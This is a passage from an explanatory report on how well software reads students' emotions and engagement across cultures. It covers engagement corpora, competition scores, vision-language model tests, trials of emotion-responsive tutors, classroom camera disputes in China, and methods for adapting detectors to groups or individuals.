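For engagement, the closest match to this design is a set of recorded conversations that resemble lessons. In the original NoXi recordings, made in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, an "expert" explains a favourite subject to a "novice" over a video link. *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J* (Funk, Okada and André, 2024) added 48 conversations in Japanese and 18 in Chinese, all recorded in Japan with nearly the same equipment and procedure. About five minutes into a session, a researcher phoned the novice or walked into the room to see how an interruption affected the conversation.

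More than forty annotators from Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan rated engagement continuously from 0 to 1. Their agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect, and any two annotators typically differed by 0.14 to 0.15. The Chinese conversations had no engagement ratings yet, so the first experiments compared Japanese with three European languages.

The researchers trained small networks on 49 measurements of face, head, body and speaking turns, using windows of 30 video frames, or a little over a second. The table gives the mean squared error for each combination, so lower is better. The last column shows the error on Japanese conversations after they briefly retrained each network on Japanese data.

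| Trained on | German | French | English | Japanese | Japanese, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| French | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| English | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Japanese | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.017 | – |
| All four | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

Taking square roots puts the errors back on the 0-to-1 scale. The German-trained network was typically off by about 0.09 on German conversations and 0.21 on Japanese ones, while the Japanese-trained network was off by 0.13 on Japanese conversations and 0.21 on each of the European groups. Funk and colleagues suggest that the English-trained network did best of the three on Japanese conversations because the English speakers came from more than ten cultural backgrounds. But the French-trained network did almost as well with speakers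 from only three or four backgrounds, so diversity probably isn't the main reason.

One short round of retraining closed nearly the whole gap. It used at most eleven Japanese sessions, because the researchers excluded 37 that had too few annotators. Retraining in the other direction cut the Japanese-trained network's error on German conversations from 0.044 to 0.011. These results are encouraging for adapting detectors to new countries, but each test set had only four sessions. The researchers also write at one point that they tested the retrained networks on training recordings, although their tables refer to test sets.

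Retraining may also have corrected for a difference in average ratings, rather than for cultural differences in behaviour. The annotators rated the Japanese sessions as more engaged on average, so a European-trained network would predict scores that were too low for them, and it could improve a lot just by learning to add a constant. The higher ratings might reflect more engaged novices or more generous annotators.

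### Which signals counted where

Funk and colleagues also calculated how closely individual signals tracked the novice's rated engagement. A correlation of 0 means no relation.

| Signal | German | French | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice's smile | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Novice's overall movement | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Expert's rated engagement | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.51 |

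The strongest relation by far is that Japanese novices looked engaged when the expert did. Funk and colleagues interpret this as a greater concern for harmony, though more interesting topics could also have engaged both people. German and English novices looked much less engaged when they fell silent, by more than 0.15 on average, while Japanese novices looked almost as engaged as when they were speaking. Accordingly, the network trained on Japanese data gave little weight to who was speaking, while the networks trained on European data relied on it.

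A student working alone with a program has no enthusiastic expert to match, so a tutoring program would lack the most informative signal from the Japanese sessions. It could still detect smiling, but smiling accounts for only about 7% of the variation in rated engagement even in those sessions. The ratings also reflect what annotators saw, so a smile like Ayu's would probably have raised her rating.

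Differences between neighbouring countries were sometimes as large as those between continents. Vigorous hand movements were associated with lower engagement among Germans (−0.13) and higher engagement among the French (0.12). The measuring software counted 8.0 nods a minute for Japanese novices, 6.1 for French novices and 6.5 for German novices. It missed many small nods, especially Japanese ones, so the true difference was probably larger, as Maynard's recordings from the 1980s would suggest.

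### The MultiMediate challenges

Since 2023, the organisers of the yearly MultiMediate competition have invited teams to estimate engagement on these recordings. They score entries with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of estimates + variance of ratings + (difference in means)²)

A score of 1 means that the estimates equal the annotators' ratings, and 0 means no agreement. Suppose a detector's estimates rise and fall exactly with the ratings and vary just as much, but are always one standard deviation too low. With both variances set to 1, the score is 2 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. A group can therefore get a much lower score just because its annotators gave higher ratings.

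In 2024 the organisers began testing entries on unfamiliar material. *MULTIMEDIATE '24* (Müller, Dietz and colleagues, 2024) describes two new test sets, one with twelve more NoXi conversations in Arabic, Italian, Indonesian and Spanish, and the other with group discussions among three or four people in the same room. The organisers added the Japanese and Chinese conversations in 2025. The table combines scores from MultiMediate's *Engagement Estimation Leaderboard*. The baseline is a simple system the organisers built for comparison.

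| System | Familiar European languages | Four new languages | Group discussion | Japanese and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 baseline | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| 2024 winner | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 | – |
| 2025 baseline | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 2025 winner | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 2026 baseline | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 2026, four leading teams | 0.80–0.82 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.59–0.66 |

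In 2024, the winner's score didn't drop on new languages, but it fell by 0.13 when the setting changed from a two-person video call to a group discussion. Müller and colleagues conclude that models tend to transfer well to new languages and that a change of setting leaves a larger gap. The evidence on languages is limited, because the speakers of the new languages took part at the same three European sites as everyone else and may have known local habits, and the Arabic score rests on two conversations. The test shows that a detector can cope with people who speak another language in the same kind of laboratory, but not how it would do in Cairo or Jakarta.

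The Japanese and Chinese recordings, which do come from another country, proved harder. *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention* (2025) describes the 2025 winners' network, which used a learned marker for the dataset each recording came from and scored 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the baseline. In 2026, three of the four leading teams scored lower on the Japanese and Chinese conversations than on the group discussions, which reverses the 2024 impression that setting matters most.

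The remaining gap may not be cultural. Teams in 2026 had 31 Japanese and Chinese conversations to train on, so a lack of local examples didn't cause their lower scores. The 2026 baseline for those conversations was trained only on Japanese and Chinese recordings and still scored 0.31, compared with 0.55 for the European baseline on European ones. Noisier labels are one possible reason for the gap, because many Japanese sessions originally had fewer annotators, and no system can reliably match an unreliable rating.

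Comparisons between years also need some caution. In May 2025, MultiMediate's organisers announced in *Updated Datasets for Cross-cultural Multi-domain Engagement Estimation* (2025) that measurements for the NoXi recordings had been out of sync with the videos and that some language labels had been wrong. They corrected both.

The leading systems combine voice, words, posture and face. When Müller and colleagues used only standard measurements of the face, head and gaze, the score was 0.28 for familiar languages and 0.13 for new ones. They interpret the lower scores of visual measurements on new languages as a sign that cultural norms affect how people show engagement. But even 0.28 is low, so a tutor that watches a silent student through a webcam would be inaccurate even for students from familiar language groups.

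The task was harder still with children. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don et al., 2026) describes the 2026 challenge, which added recordings of English-speaking children playing with each other or with a robot. Systems had to label the play with categories such as "aimless" or "cooperative". The four leading teams' agreement with the annotators, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The team with the best average on adult conversation (0.74) had the worst average on the children (0.22). The adult and child tasks use different labels, so age isn't the only difference between them. The organisers also report that progress on the older tasks seems to be levelling off.

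### Asking a vision-language model

Developers can also use an existing vision-language model to interpret facial expressions instead of training their own. These models are trained on enormous numbers of web images, so they have no single home group, and outsiders can't check whose faces appear most often in the training data.

The most encouraging result comes from a test on 672 pictures of 43 actors, summarised in EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*. GPT-4o labelled 86% correctly, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. The researchers found no significant difference by the actors' race. All the pictures came from one collection, so differences between laboratories can't have hidden or created a gap. But with only 43 actors, the racial groups were small, and the collection is well known, so it may have been in the models' training data. Actors of different races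 who pose for the same American team also don't represent different cultures. The models labelled 36% to 52% of fearful faces as surprised, and the Fore also found these two expressions hard to tell apart.

In a 2026 test of other models on AI-generated faces, accuracy differed between racial groups by 3.9 percentage points for the leading models and by 9.4 to 17.1 points for smaller models that run on a local computer. Generated faces don't belong to real people who learned a culture's rules for showing emotion, so these gaps come from how the models handle appearance or how the image generator drew the faces. A school that runs a small model on its own computers to protect students' privacy might therefore accept a larger gap.

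Most tests of these models report no results by group. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), four of twenty models got more than 60% right overall. Some exceeded 70% on RAF-DB, but the best reached only about 50% on AffectNet, whose human annotators often disagreed. Most models recognised over 80% of happy faces, but almost all failed on contempt.

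In the comparison of four collections, every vision-language model also favoured "happy", and several nearly always missed fear, disgust and anger on the hardest collection. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* They tested models on equal numbers of clips for eleven emotions and found that the models were better at recognising emotions whose names are more common in books. The correlation between recognition and English word frequency was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL.

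Chinese word frequency gave lower correlations (0.63 and 0.75), but common emotion words are largely the same in the two languages, so the result can't show whether English vocabulary shapes how the models read faces. Whatever the cause, a tendency to choose "happy" does the most harm where students smile to hide trouble, even if it is equally strong for every group. Agarwal and colleagues also found that shuffling the frames of a clip barely changed the models' accuracy, which suggests they may be poor at detecting confusion, since it may show for only a second or two.

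Small gaps may also be artefacts of scoring. Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, used 2,500 generated portraits that four psychology experts each rated on forty emotions. The experts agreed little on most of the emotions, and a model could fall below or above their level of agreement depending on how the researcher read its answer. A difference of a few points between two groups of faces means little if the scoring method can matter that much.

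Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. In 2026, the industry analyst firm AIMultiple tested twelve recent models on 70 pictures of faces, and they scored between 51% and 67%. Claude Fable 5 got 63% and GPT-5.6 Luna 53%, but with so few pictures that difference could be chance. For one picture labelled "fear", 47 of 60 answers were "sadness", so the mistake may be in the label rather than the answers. The set is far too small to compare cultural groups.

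### The share that belongs to culture

No experiment has tested both groups under one protocol and had annotators from both countries label everyone, so the gaps above are better treated as upper limits. For posed faces, the Swedish–Japanese swap removed 41% to 56% of the accuracy above guessing, but an unknown part of that loss came from the photographers. For conversations, the four leading systems of 2026 scored 0.15 to 0.22 lower on Japanese and Chinese recordings than on European ones, and an unknown part of that gap came from the ratings.

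Cowen and colleagues' comparison probably gives the best estimate for faces, because their American and Japanese viewers watched the same videos under the same instructions. Even after the researchers rescaled the strength of each movement, the American model's correlation for Japanese viewers was about a sixth lower than that of a model trained on Japanese viewers. That figure is based on averages over many people, so the loss for one student could be quite different.

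Accuracy seems to fall most for anger and sadness between Sweden and Japan, and it also falls for neutral faces. Misreading neutral faces could matter most in a tutor, because students spend much of a lesson looking neutral. Happiness usually transfers best, but the Swedish-trained networks failed to recognise Japanese smiles.

None of these experiments measured the loss for confusion or boredom, and the participants who showed engagement were mostly adults who stood and talked to another person. Okur's detectors learned from real pupils, but only Turkish ones. A study that recorded Turkish and American pupils in the same lessons could measure both differences between annotators and this loss, by training a detector on one country's pupils and testing it on the other's. The study would also need the pupils' own reports, because a detector that misclassified confused smiles as happiness in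 both countries would show no loss between them.

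## What a misreading does to a student

A wrong label affects a student only when someone or something acts on it. If the software labels Ayu's smile as happy and the program ignores the label, the mistake does her no harm. But most tutors use the label to choose the next step, so different mistakes harm students in different ways.

If the program misses Ayu's confusion, she doesn't get the explanation she needed. She gets a harder question, answers it wrongly and may decide she is bad at probability. A false alarm hurts a different student, such as a boy who lowers his brow when he concentrates. The program interrupts him to ask whether he is stuck, and he loses his concentration. If it also makes the problem easier, he spends the lesson on things he can already do. And if the program reports to a teacher, he may have to explain why he looked unhappy or distracted when he was working.

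In *Addressing Biases in AI Emotion Recognition for Education Equity*, Ashwin names two dangers of biased detectors in classrooms, inappropriate interventions and missing support, but doesn't measure how often either happens.

A tutor can also identify an emotion correctly and still respond in the wrong way. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of tutors that respond to emotion, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues use boredom as an example. Students get bored when a task seems pointless, but also when it is far too hard or far too easy, and each case needs a different remedy. In one experiment, telling students who were weak at maths how relevant it was to their lives made them value it less, apparently because they found the message threatening.

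Confusion can even help students learn. In two experiments with 63 and 76 learners, animated characters contradicted each other about a badly designed scientific study. Learners who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, while the contradictions made no difference to the others. The researchers couldn't assign people to be confused, so the confused learners may have been paying closer attention. Still, a tutor that steps in whenever a student looks puzzled might remove some of the thinking that helps the student remember the lesson.

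### Counting the alarms

How often a tutor makes these mistakes depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose a program checks a student's face at 1,000 moments, and the student is confused at 100 of them. The program raises an alarm whenever it detects confusion. Its sensitivity is the share of confused moments that set off an alarm, and its specificity is the share of the other moments that don't. Teachers and students would probably care most about precision, the share of alarms that are right.

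The table compares two groups of students who are confused equally often. The program learned from faces like those in group A and reads group B less well. All the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confused moments | 100 | 100 |
| Other moments | 900 | 900 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 45% |
| Specificity | 90% | 85% |
| Right alarms | 70 | 45 |
| False alarms | 90 | 135 |
| All alarms | 160 | 180 |
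| Precision | 44% | 25% |
| Confused moments missed | 30 | 55 |

Precision is low even for group A because the student is confused at only 100 of the 1,000 moments. In a hard lesson where the student is confused at 300 moments, the same program would raise 210 correct alarms and 70 false ones, for a precision of 75%. Real tutors' precision can fall in this range; for example, MathBuddy's users agreed with only 57% of its "negative" labels.

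Group B gets more alarms than group A but less help. A school that counted alarms would conclude that group B was struggling more, although both groups were confused equally often. The program would also miss more than half of group B's confused moments, and nobody would notice because it doesn't record the moments it misses.

The tutor can also help one group and hurt the other. Suppose a correct alarm saves a student one minute of floundering and a false one wastes thirty seconds. Group A gains 70 minutes and loses 45, a net gain of 25 minutes. Group B gains 45 minutes and loses 67.5, a net loss of 22.5 minutes. A trial that enrolled equal numbers from both groups and reported only the average would make the tutor look very slightly helpful.

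Developers could make the program check twice before it interrupts. If the errors on the two checks were unrelated, group A's precision would rise to 84% and group B's to 50%, though the program would miss 80 of group B's 100 confused moments. But the errors probably are related. A student who lowers his brow whenever he concentrates will trigger both checks, and both will miss the confusion of a student who habitually smiles when she is lost. Checking twice filters out errors caused by a sneeze or a shadow, but not errors caused by habits, and cultural differences in expression are mostly habitual.

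### Early tutors that responded to emotion

Since the 2000s, researchers have tested whether it helps for a tutor to respond to the emotions it detects in students. The best-known experiment used AutoTutor, the program that taught by conversation. Sidney D'Mello and others built a version that inferred boredom, confusion and frustration from the dialogue and the student's face and body movements. It responded with encouragement, often blaming the material rather than the student, and its animated face and voice showed matching emotion. In 2010 the researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to the ordinary or the emotion-sensing version for two half-hour sessions.

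Learners who knew little about the subject learned more from the emotional tutor than from the ordinary one, but only in the second session. Learners who already knew a lot learned less from the emotional tutor in the first session. Gains grew from one session to the next with the emotional tutor and levelled off with the ordinary one. Perhaps sympathy is welcome after a learner has struggled for a while but gets in the way when a learner is doing fine.

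We can't tell from this result how much the detection contributed. The emotional tutor differed from the ordinary one in its words, voice and face as well as its timing. To isolate the value of detection, researchers would need a third tutor that gave the same sympathy at random moments.

An experiment with UNC-ITSPOKE, a physics tutor designed to detect uncertainty in the student's voice, did include that kind of control. Some students got extra explanation when they sounded unsure, others got the same kind of explanation at random points, and others got none. The first group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was a weak test of the idea because the detector's errors had reduced how often the tutor responded to uncertainty.

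| System | Learners | What it responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional AutoTutor | 84 | Boredom, confusion, frustration | Low-knowledge learners gained in session two; high-knowledge learners did worse in session one |
| GazeTutor | 48 | Looking away from the screen | High-aptitude learners gained much more; low-aptitude learners gained somewhat less |
| UNC-ITSPOKE | 72 | Uncertain voice | Slightly better than the controls, not significant |
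| Affective Learning Companion | 61 children | Face, posture, skin response, pressure on the mouse | No significant overall effect on perseverance, frustration or motivation |

AutoTutor mainly helped weaker students, while GazeTutor mainly helped stronger ones. GazeTutor told students to pay attention and repeated whatever they seemed to have missed, which may help students more if they can follow the material the second time. People also look away to think, so some of those reminders probably interrupted students who were working something out. So a school can't assume that an emotion-reading tutor will help the students who most need help.

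How much students like a tutor is also a poor guide to how much they learn from it. In another experiment that D'Mello and colleagues describe, 80 learners preferred a tutor that responded to their inferred feelings but learned no more with it.

D'Mello and colleagues, who developed several of these systems themselves, conclude that the benefits almost always depended on who the learner was or on features of the session, and that emotion detection is unlikely ever to be perfect. They list gender, prior knowledge and scholastic aptitude as the relevant learner differences, but not culture.

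### Trials of 2025 and 2026

Newer tutors talk far more fluently than older ones, but researchers have seldom tested their use of emotion as rigorously. Neither the MathBuddy study nor Feng and colleagues' simulation could show whether reading emotion helps students learn.

*An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback* describes a 30-day field study of adults on an online public-speaking course. They received feedback on the emotions in their face, voice and words, and practised with an AI tutor. The researchers compared their presentation scores at the start and the end. People usually get better at presenting when they practise for a month, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the emotional feedback from the effect of practice. The system's own software also produced the scores, so speakers may have learned to perform in ways that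 score well. One conversation with the tutor and five minutes of use counted as enough exposure.

*Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (2025) has a similar weakness. Participation and performance generally rose after students received emotional feedback, especially among those the software classified as motivated. Results were much less consistent for students it classified as stressed or frustrated, whom such a system is supposed to help. Zhang and Leong relied on survey answers and correlations from their 300 vocational students, which show what students thought of the system but not what they would have learned without it.

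Students also differ in the kind of sympathy they want. In *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning*, Jung (2026) surveyed 38 online students about the support they wanted from a chatbot. An "encouraging coach" appealed to 37%, a "calm mentor" to 32% and a "direct problem solver" to 26%. In interviews, one student said that being extra empathetic "would feel fake", while another wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the stress before offering help. So two equally frustrated students can react in opposite ways to the same sympathetic words, even if the chatbot detects their frustration perfectly.

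Jung then had 25 people compare mock-ups. A chatbot that changed its tone automatically seemed simple to use but unpredictable, and some people felt they weren't in control. In the final design, the chatbot suggested a change of tone, and the student accepted or dismissed it with one tap. Most participants (88%) favoured this design over a chatbot that didn't adapt. The suggestions followed a script, so no software was reading anyone's emotions, and Jung measured preferences rather than learning. But the design does show that a misreading can do little harm, since a student who sees "Switch to empathetic mode?" and doesn't need it can dismiss it in about a second.

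No published trial seems to have measured whether students from different cultural groups learn more or less from a tutor that reads emotion. The closest evidence concerns AI teaching agents in general. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) pooled 27 experiments and found that agents based on generative AI raised academic performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was larger in "collectivist" cultures, but the studies compared probably also differed in subject, age group and teaching method. The result weakens any assumption that AI tutors in general work best in the West, but it doesn't measure the effect of reading emotion. A tutor's explanations could help students in Jakarta a great deal even if reading their emotions through a camera made it slightly less helpful.

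### When the label goes to a teacher

When a tutor uses an emotion label only to choose its next hint, a misreading leads to one unsuitable hint, and the student's next answer gives the program a chance to recover. Some systems also add up the labels and show the totals to a teacher, a school or a parent. The misreading then lasts longer and reaches people who can reward or punish the student. The student may never see the totals, and so may be unable to dispute them.

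Adding up labels over time makes consistent errors worse. For example, software that scores attention by raised heads would rank a student who takes notes by hand below one who daydreams while facing the front, and a longer recording would make the school more confident in the wrong ranking.

*Multimodal Performance Prediction in Online Learning Using Bi-LSTM and Mixture of Experts* describes a model that predicts students' final exam scores from data including their facial expressions in class, gender, political affiliation and place of origin. If a school acted on such predictions, a student who keeps a still face because of how she was brought up might start the term with a lower expected grade. The researchers ask whether facial features improve the predictions, not whether the faces show what students felt. A facial habit could predict grades just because it is common in a region with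 weaker schools.

In November 2026, a much simpler measurement caused a public dispute in China. Nanjing University had refitted 113 classrooms on its Xianlin campus with cameras and AI software for about 31.5 million yuan ($4.7 million). A leaked screenshot, reproduced in China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), shows a lecture with 159 expected students, of whom the system counted 95. It lists a "heads-up rate" of 92.63%, or 88 of the 95. The software didn't estimate emotions, so a rule against emotion recognition might not cover it. But people used the figure as a measure of attention, and the seven students with lowered heads could have been reading, writing or asleep.

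On 4 November the university said that the system no longer counted raised heads, that attendance would not affect course marks, and that the system did not recognise faces without authorisation, according to Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026). A commentator in Jimu News' *南大启用智慧教室引争议，使用边界到底在哪里* (2026) pointed out that "no longer" implies it had been counting them, and that the tender documents had asked for facial recognition. The university could have bought facial recognition and left it switched off, but the students had no way to check.

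The Jimu commentator also argued that students might force themselves to look up for the camera if they believed the figure counted. The blogger Ye Kefei, translated by China Digital Times, made a similar point and added that the measure penalises ordinary parts of learning, such as feeling confused or stopping to think.

These were predictions, but some testimony suggests that cameras change behaviour. In Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China's AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026), Han Yanyan, a lecturer at another university with such a system, says she constantly told her students, "Heads up, look at me." She also gave up her usual jokes and kept close to the textbook, in case the software flagged a remark as off-topic. Students at two other universities told the reporters that staff had indicated heads-up rates were becoming part of teachers' evaluations. Han relaxed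 after some months, when she saw that no colleague had been disciplined. Nobody has counted how many students or lecturers react as she did, but such reactions could raise heads-up rates without anyone paying more attention.

Chinese schools had faced similar disputes. In 2018, a secondary school in Hangzhou installed cameras that scanned pupils every thirty seconds and sorted their expressions into categories such as happy, angry and confused. One pupil told reporters that they no longer dared to be distracted in lessons. In 2019, a primary school in Jinhua fitted children with headbands that estimated their concentration from brain signals and shared the scores with teachers and parents. A pupil there said that low scores led to punishment at home. The authorities halted the scheme after a public outcry.

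The school in Hangzhou may have wanted the distracted pupil's new habits. But a pupil who has learned to look attentive will also look attentive when confused, which makes the camera less useful for finding children who need help, the one purpose most people would support. A student with Ayu's temperament already hides her confusion from teachers, and a score that reaches her parents would give her another reason to hide it.

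### Teachers misread faces too

It would be unfair to expect software to read students' emotions more accurately than any teacher can. D'Mello and colleagues note that people are not very good at perceiving other people's emotions and overestimate their own ability. Even trained experts disagreed about the students in Okur's study.

Teachers can also misread some children more often than others. Amy Halberstadt, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and her colleagues asked 178 people training to be teachers in the United States to identify emotions in the faces of Black and white children. According to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds That Prospective Teachers Perceive Black Children as Angry* (2020), participants were 1.16 times as likely to mistake one of five other emotions for anger in a Black boy's face as in a white boy's, and 1.74 times as likely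 in a Black girl's face as in a white girl's.

Prejudice seems to have worked partly by favouring white children. Halberstadt says in NC State's *Future Teachers More Likely to View Black Children as Angry* (2020) that participants with more racial bias were somewhat more likely to give white children the benefit of the doubt. An earlier study by her group (NC State, 2018) looked for the same anger bias in 40 trainee teachers, using 20 Black and white faces.

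Halberstadt suggests that mistakenly seeing anger in Black students' faces may help explain why American schools suspend and expel them more often than white students, often for the same behaviour. The experiment can't confirm this, because the participants judged faces on a screen and disciplined nobody. They were also trainees, and Halberstadt hoped to repeat the study with practising teachers (Education Week, 2020). Most of the trainees were white women, as are most American public-school teachers. The American Psychological Association (2020) notes that the study had too few participants from any other single group to analyse separately, so the results can't show whether Black trainees made the same mistakes.

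The study gives good reason not to treat teachers' judgments of emotion as the standard of accuracy. It gives less reason to replace those judgments with software, because a detector trained on labels from people like those in the study would learn to misread Black girls' faces as angry in the same way, and would do so in every school that bought it. Thirty teachers in a school at least make somewhat different mistakes, so a pupil whom one of them misreads may do better with another.

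Teachers can also recover from a misreading. A teacher who thinks a girl looks angry can ask her what is wrong, remember that she always looks like that before lunch, or see from her homework that she understands the work. Some teachers never ask, and a teacher with thirty pupils will miss many confused faces. A tutor could also ask, and it has only one student to watch.

The right comparison also depends on where the student is. For a student working alone at home, the alternative to an emotion-reading tutor is usually the same tutor without the camera, which can still use the student's answers, pauses and requests for hints. In a classroom, the alternative is a teacher who knows the pupils. Researchers could compare teachers with software by having them judge the same pupils in the same lessons, then checking their judgements against the pupils' own reports and later test results, separately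 for each cultural group. The software might well be more accurate than a stranger but less accurate than a teacher who had known the class for a year.

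## The case for repairing the detectors

Many engineers and learning scientists see misreading students as a measurable fault that developers can correct once they know whom the software misreads and how. They would welcome a comparison between software and teachers because it would show them what to fix. Some corrections already work in the laboratory. Cowen's group rescaled the strength of each facial movement and recovered most of the accuracy that an American model had lost on Japanese faces. Funk's team closed nearly the whole gap on Japanese conversations with one short round of retraining.

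A tutor that ignores emotion also makes mistakes, because it treats a student who is about to give up like one who is enjoying the problem. Alwyn Lee, who leads the EmoSense project at NTU Singapore, argues that a teacher with 30 to 40 pupils can't accurately observe them all, and that what the teacher notices depends partly on where pupils sit and how expressive their faces are. Pupils who have learned to keep a still face may therefore already get less help. A camera on each pupil's device solves the seating problem, but software also reads expressive faces more easily.

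### Telling the model a student's group

The most obvious repair is to train on more kinds of faces. Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Universality*, introduced GCC-FER, a collection of 23,934 five-second clips of people they classed as African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. Each clip is labelled with one of the six basic emotions or as neutral. The researchers also built a model that adjusts its calculations to the person's group:

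1. Software measures 20 action units in each clip, and the researchers average each unit over all the clips from a group. The result is a profile of how much that group's faces typically move.
2. The model converts the profile into a scale and a shift for each of its 768 features, which are the numbers it uses to describe a clip. It refines these values during training.
3. For each new clip, it multiplies every feature by the group's scale and adds the group's shift.
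4. A classifier chooses an emotion from the adjusted features.

As an invented example, suppose a feature that responds to a tense brow has a value of 0.4. A scale of 1.5 and a shift of 0.1 for one group would change it to 0.7, and a scale of 0.8 with no shift for another would change it to 0.32. The same brow could then count as angry in the first group and neutral in the second. The model can make this kind of correction if one group moves its brows less than another when angry.

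The researchers measured average recall. They calculated the share of each emotion's clips that the model identified, then averaged the seven shares, so rare emotions counted as much as common ones. Guessing would score about 14%.

| Version of the model | Average recall |
|---|---|
| No group information | 54.2% |
| Group label, with no action-unit profile | 57.0% |
| A separate classifier for each group | 59.4% |
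| Action-unit profile, kept fixed | 59.5% |
| Action-unit profile, refined in training | 61.7% |

The 7.5-point gain is substantial but is weak evidence about culture. Two annotators and a face-analysis program assigned each person to a group by appearance, and the researchers kept a clip if two of the three agreed. An actor of Korean descent who grew up in Los Angeles would count as East Asian. People learn display rules from those around them, so appearance is a poor guide to which rules someone follows.

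The groups also came from different sources. The African and South Asian clips are from YouTube, while the Caucasian and East Asian ones are from DFEW, the collection of film clips. As with the Swedish and Japanese photographs, cultural differences are mixed up with differences between collections. The group label also shows whether a clip comes from a film, which helps in guessing the emotion because films supply only 43% of the clips but about two-thirds of the fearful and surprised ones. Neutral faces make up 35% of the South Asian clips and 14% of the East Asian ones. The model could improve by learning these proportions without getting any better at reading faces.

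A test on DFEW alone avoids this problem, since all its clips come from films. Without any adjustment, the model scored 53.1%. When Singh and colleagues gave everyone the same adjustment, based on the average profile of all four groups, it scored 58.9%. Group-specific adjustments raised the score to 63.9%. So more than half the gain came from an adjustment that couldn't have corrected for differences between groups. The other five points may reflect those differences, or differences between film industries. A rival model that had first been trained on large general collections did slightly better, at 65.5%, without using any group information.

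The researchers don't compare each group's accuracy before and after the adjustment. They report results for four models, each trained on one group, which ranged from 63.1% for Caucasian faces to 58.3% for South Asian faces. Without matching figures for the original model, it's unclear whether the adjustment narrowed the gap between groups, which could widen even as the average rises by 7.5 points.

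They also found that the adjusted model's internal features formed clearer clusters by group, which they interpret as a reduction in bias. The clusters show that the model distinguishes the groups, but it could do that and still read emotions badly in one of them.

### The risk of stereotyping

A tutor that adjusts to a student's group needs to know the group. The school could enter it, or the software could guess it from the student's face. Singh's team trained a program to guess the group, and it was right 88% of the time. A tutor that relied on it would use the wrong settings for about one student in eight. The error rate would probably be higher in a real school, because the researchers had removed the clips whose group was hard to judge. Students of mixed ancestry also may not fit any of the four groups.

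Even with correct group labels, the tutor could misread individuals, because many students don't match their group's average. A student who is unusually expressive for her group would look even more emotional after the adjustment, so the tutor could read mild annoyance as anger.

In *MetaPal*, Shao, Wu and colleagues describe a prototype language tutor that comes closer to stereotyping. It talks with international students through an animated character while reading their faces and voices. Its developers based the weights in its decision rules on Geert Hofstede's scores, which rate whole countries on traits such as individualism. The system relies more on face and tone of voice for students from "high-context" cultures, where people are thought to leave more unsaid, and more on words for students from "low-context" ones.

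Shao and colleagues tried it with a small, unspecified number of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese students. They report that the system's settings shifted as the theory predicted, and consider this a sign that the approach is feasible. But they had built the theory into the settings, so the shift isn't evidence that the settings suited the students. National averages are also hard to apply to international students, who have left the country the averages describe and are adapting to another.

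In one session, a student said "Thank you for your help" with a flat expression, and the character smiled and explained how people show gratitude in the West. The student concluded that "thank you" needs a smile to be sincere. Some language learners will want to know about such customs, but the program treated the flat face as a mistake to correct, which a mathematics tutor would have no good reason to do.

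The adjustment that is the same for everyone may be the safest option in Singh's results. It provided over half the benefit on film clips, and a school could use it without recording anyone's ethnicity.

### Learning one student's face

A tutor could also learn how each student's face behaves instead of relying on group patterns. Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt at this in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*. They used cameras, microphones and a wristband to record 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13 (17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia) during therapy sessions of about 25 minutes with a small humanoid robot. Five experts then watched the recordings and rated each child's engagement and how pleasant and intense the child's feelings seemed.

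The researchers first trained one network on recordings of all the children. They then copied its later layers to make separate versions for each country, for boys and girls within each country, and for each child. They trained each version further on recordings of that group or child. This let each child's layers specialise while keeping what the network had learned from the other children.

The personalised network estimated engagement significantly better than the shared one for 31 of the 35 children. Averaged over engagement and both measures of feeling, its agreement with the experts was 0.59, while the experts' agreement with one another was about 0.55. Body movement had opposite effects on its engagement estimates in the two countries. This difference could be cultural, but the two groups also differed in their scores on a standard autism rating scale.

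Estimates got worse for the two girls in the Japanese group. With only two children in that branch, the network fitted their training recordings too closely. The method can therefore give worse estimates for the small groups it is supposed to help, which matters for a school with only a few pupils from a particular background.

The method is also labour-intensive, because experts had to label footage of every child. Rudovic and colleagues recorded one session per child and tested the network on other moments from the same session, so they couldn't show whether it would still work for that child a week later. They also compared the whole set of personalised layers with a single shared network, which doesn't show how much the country layer contributed.

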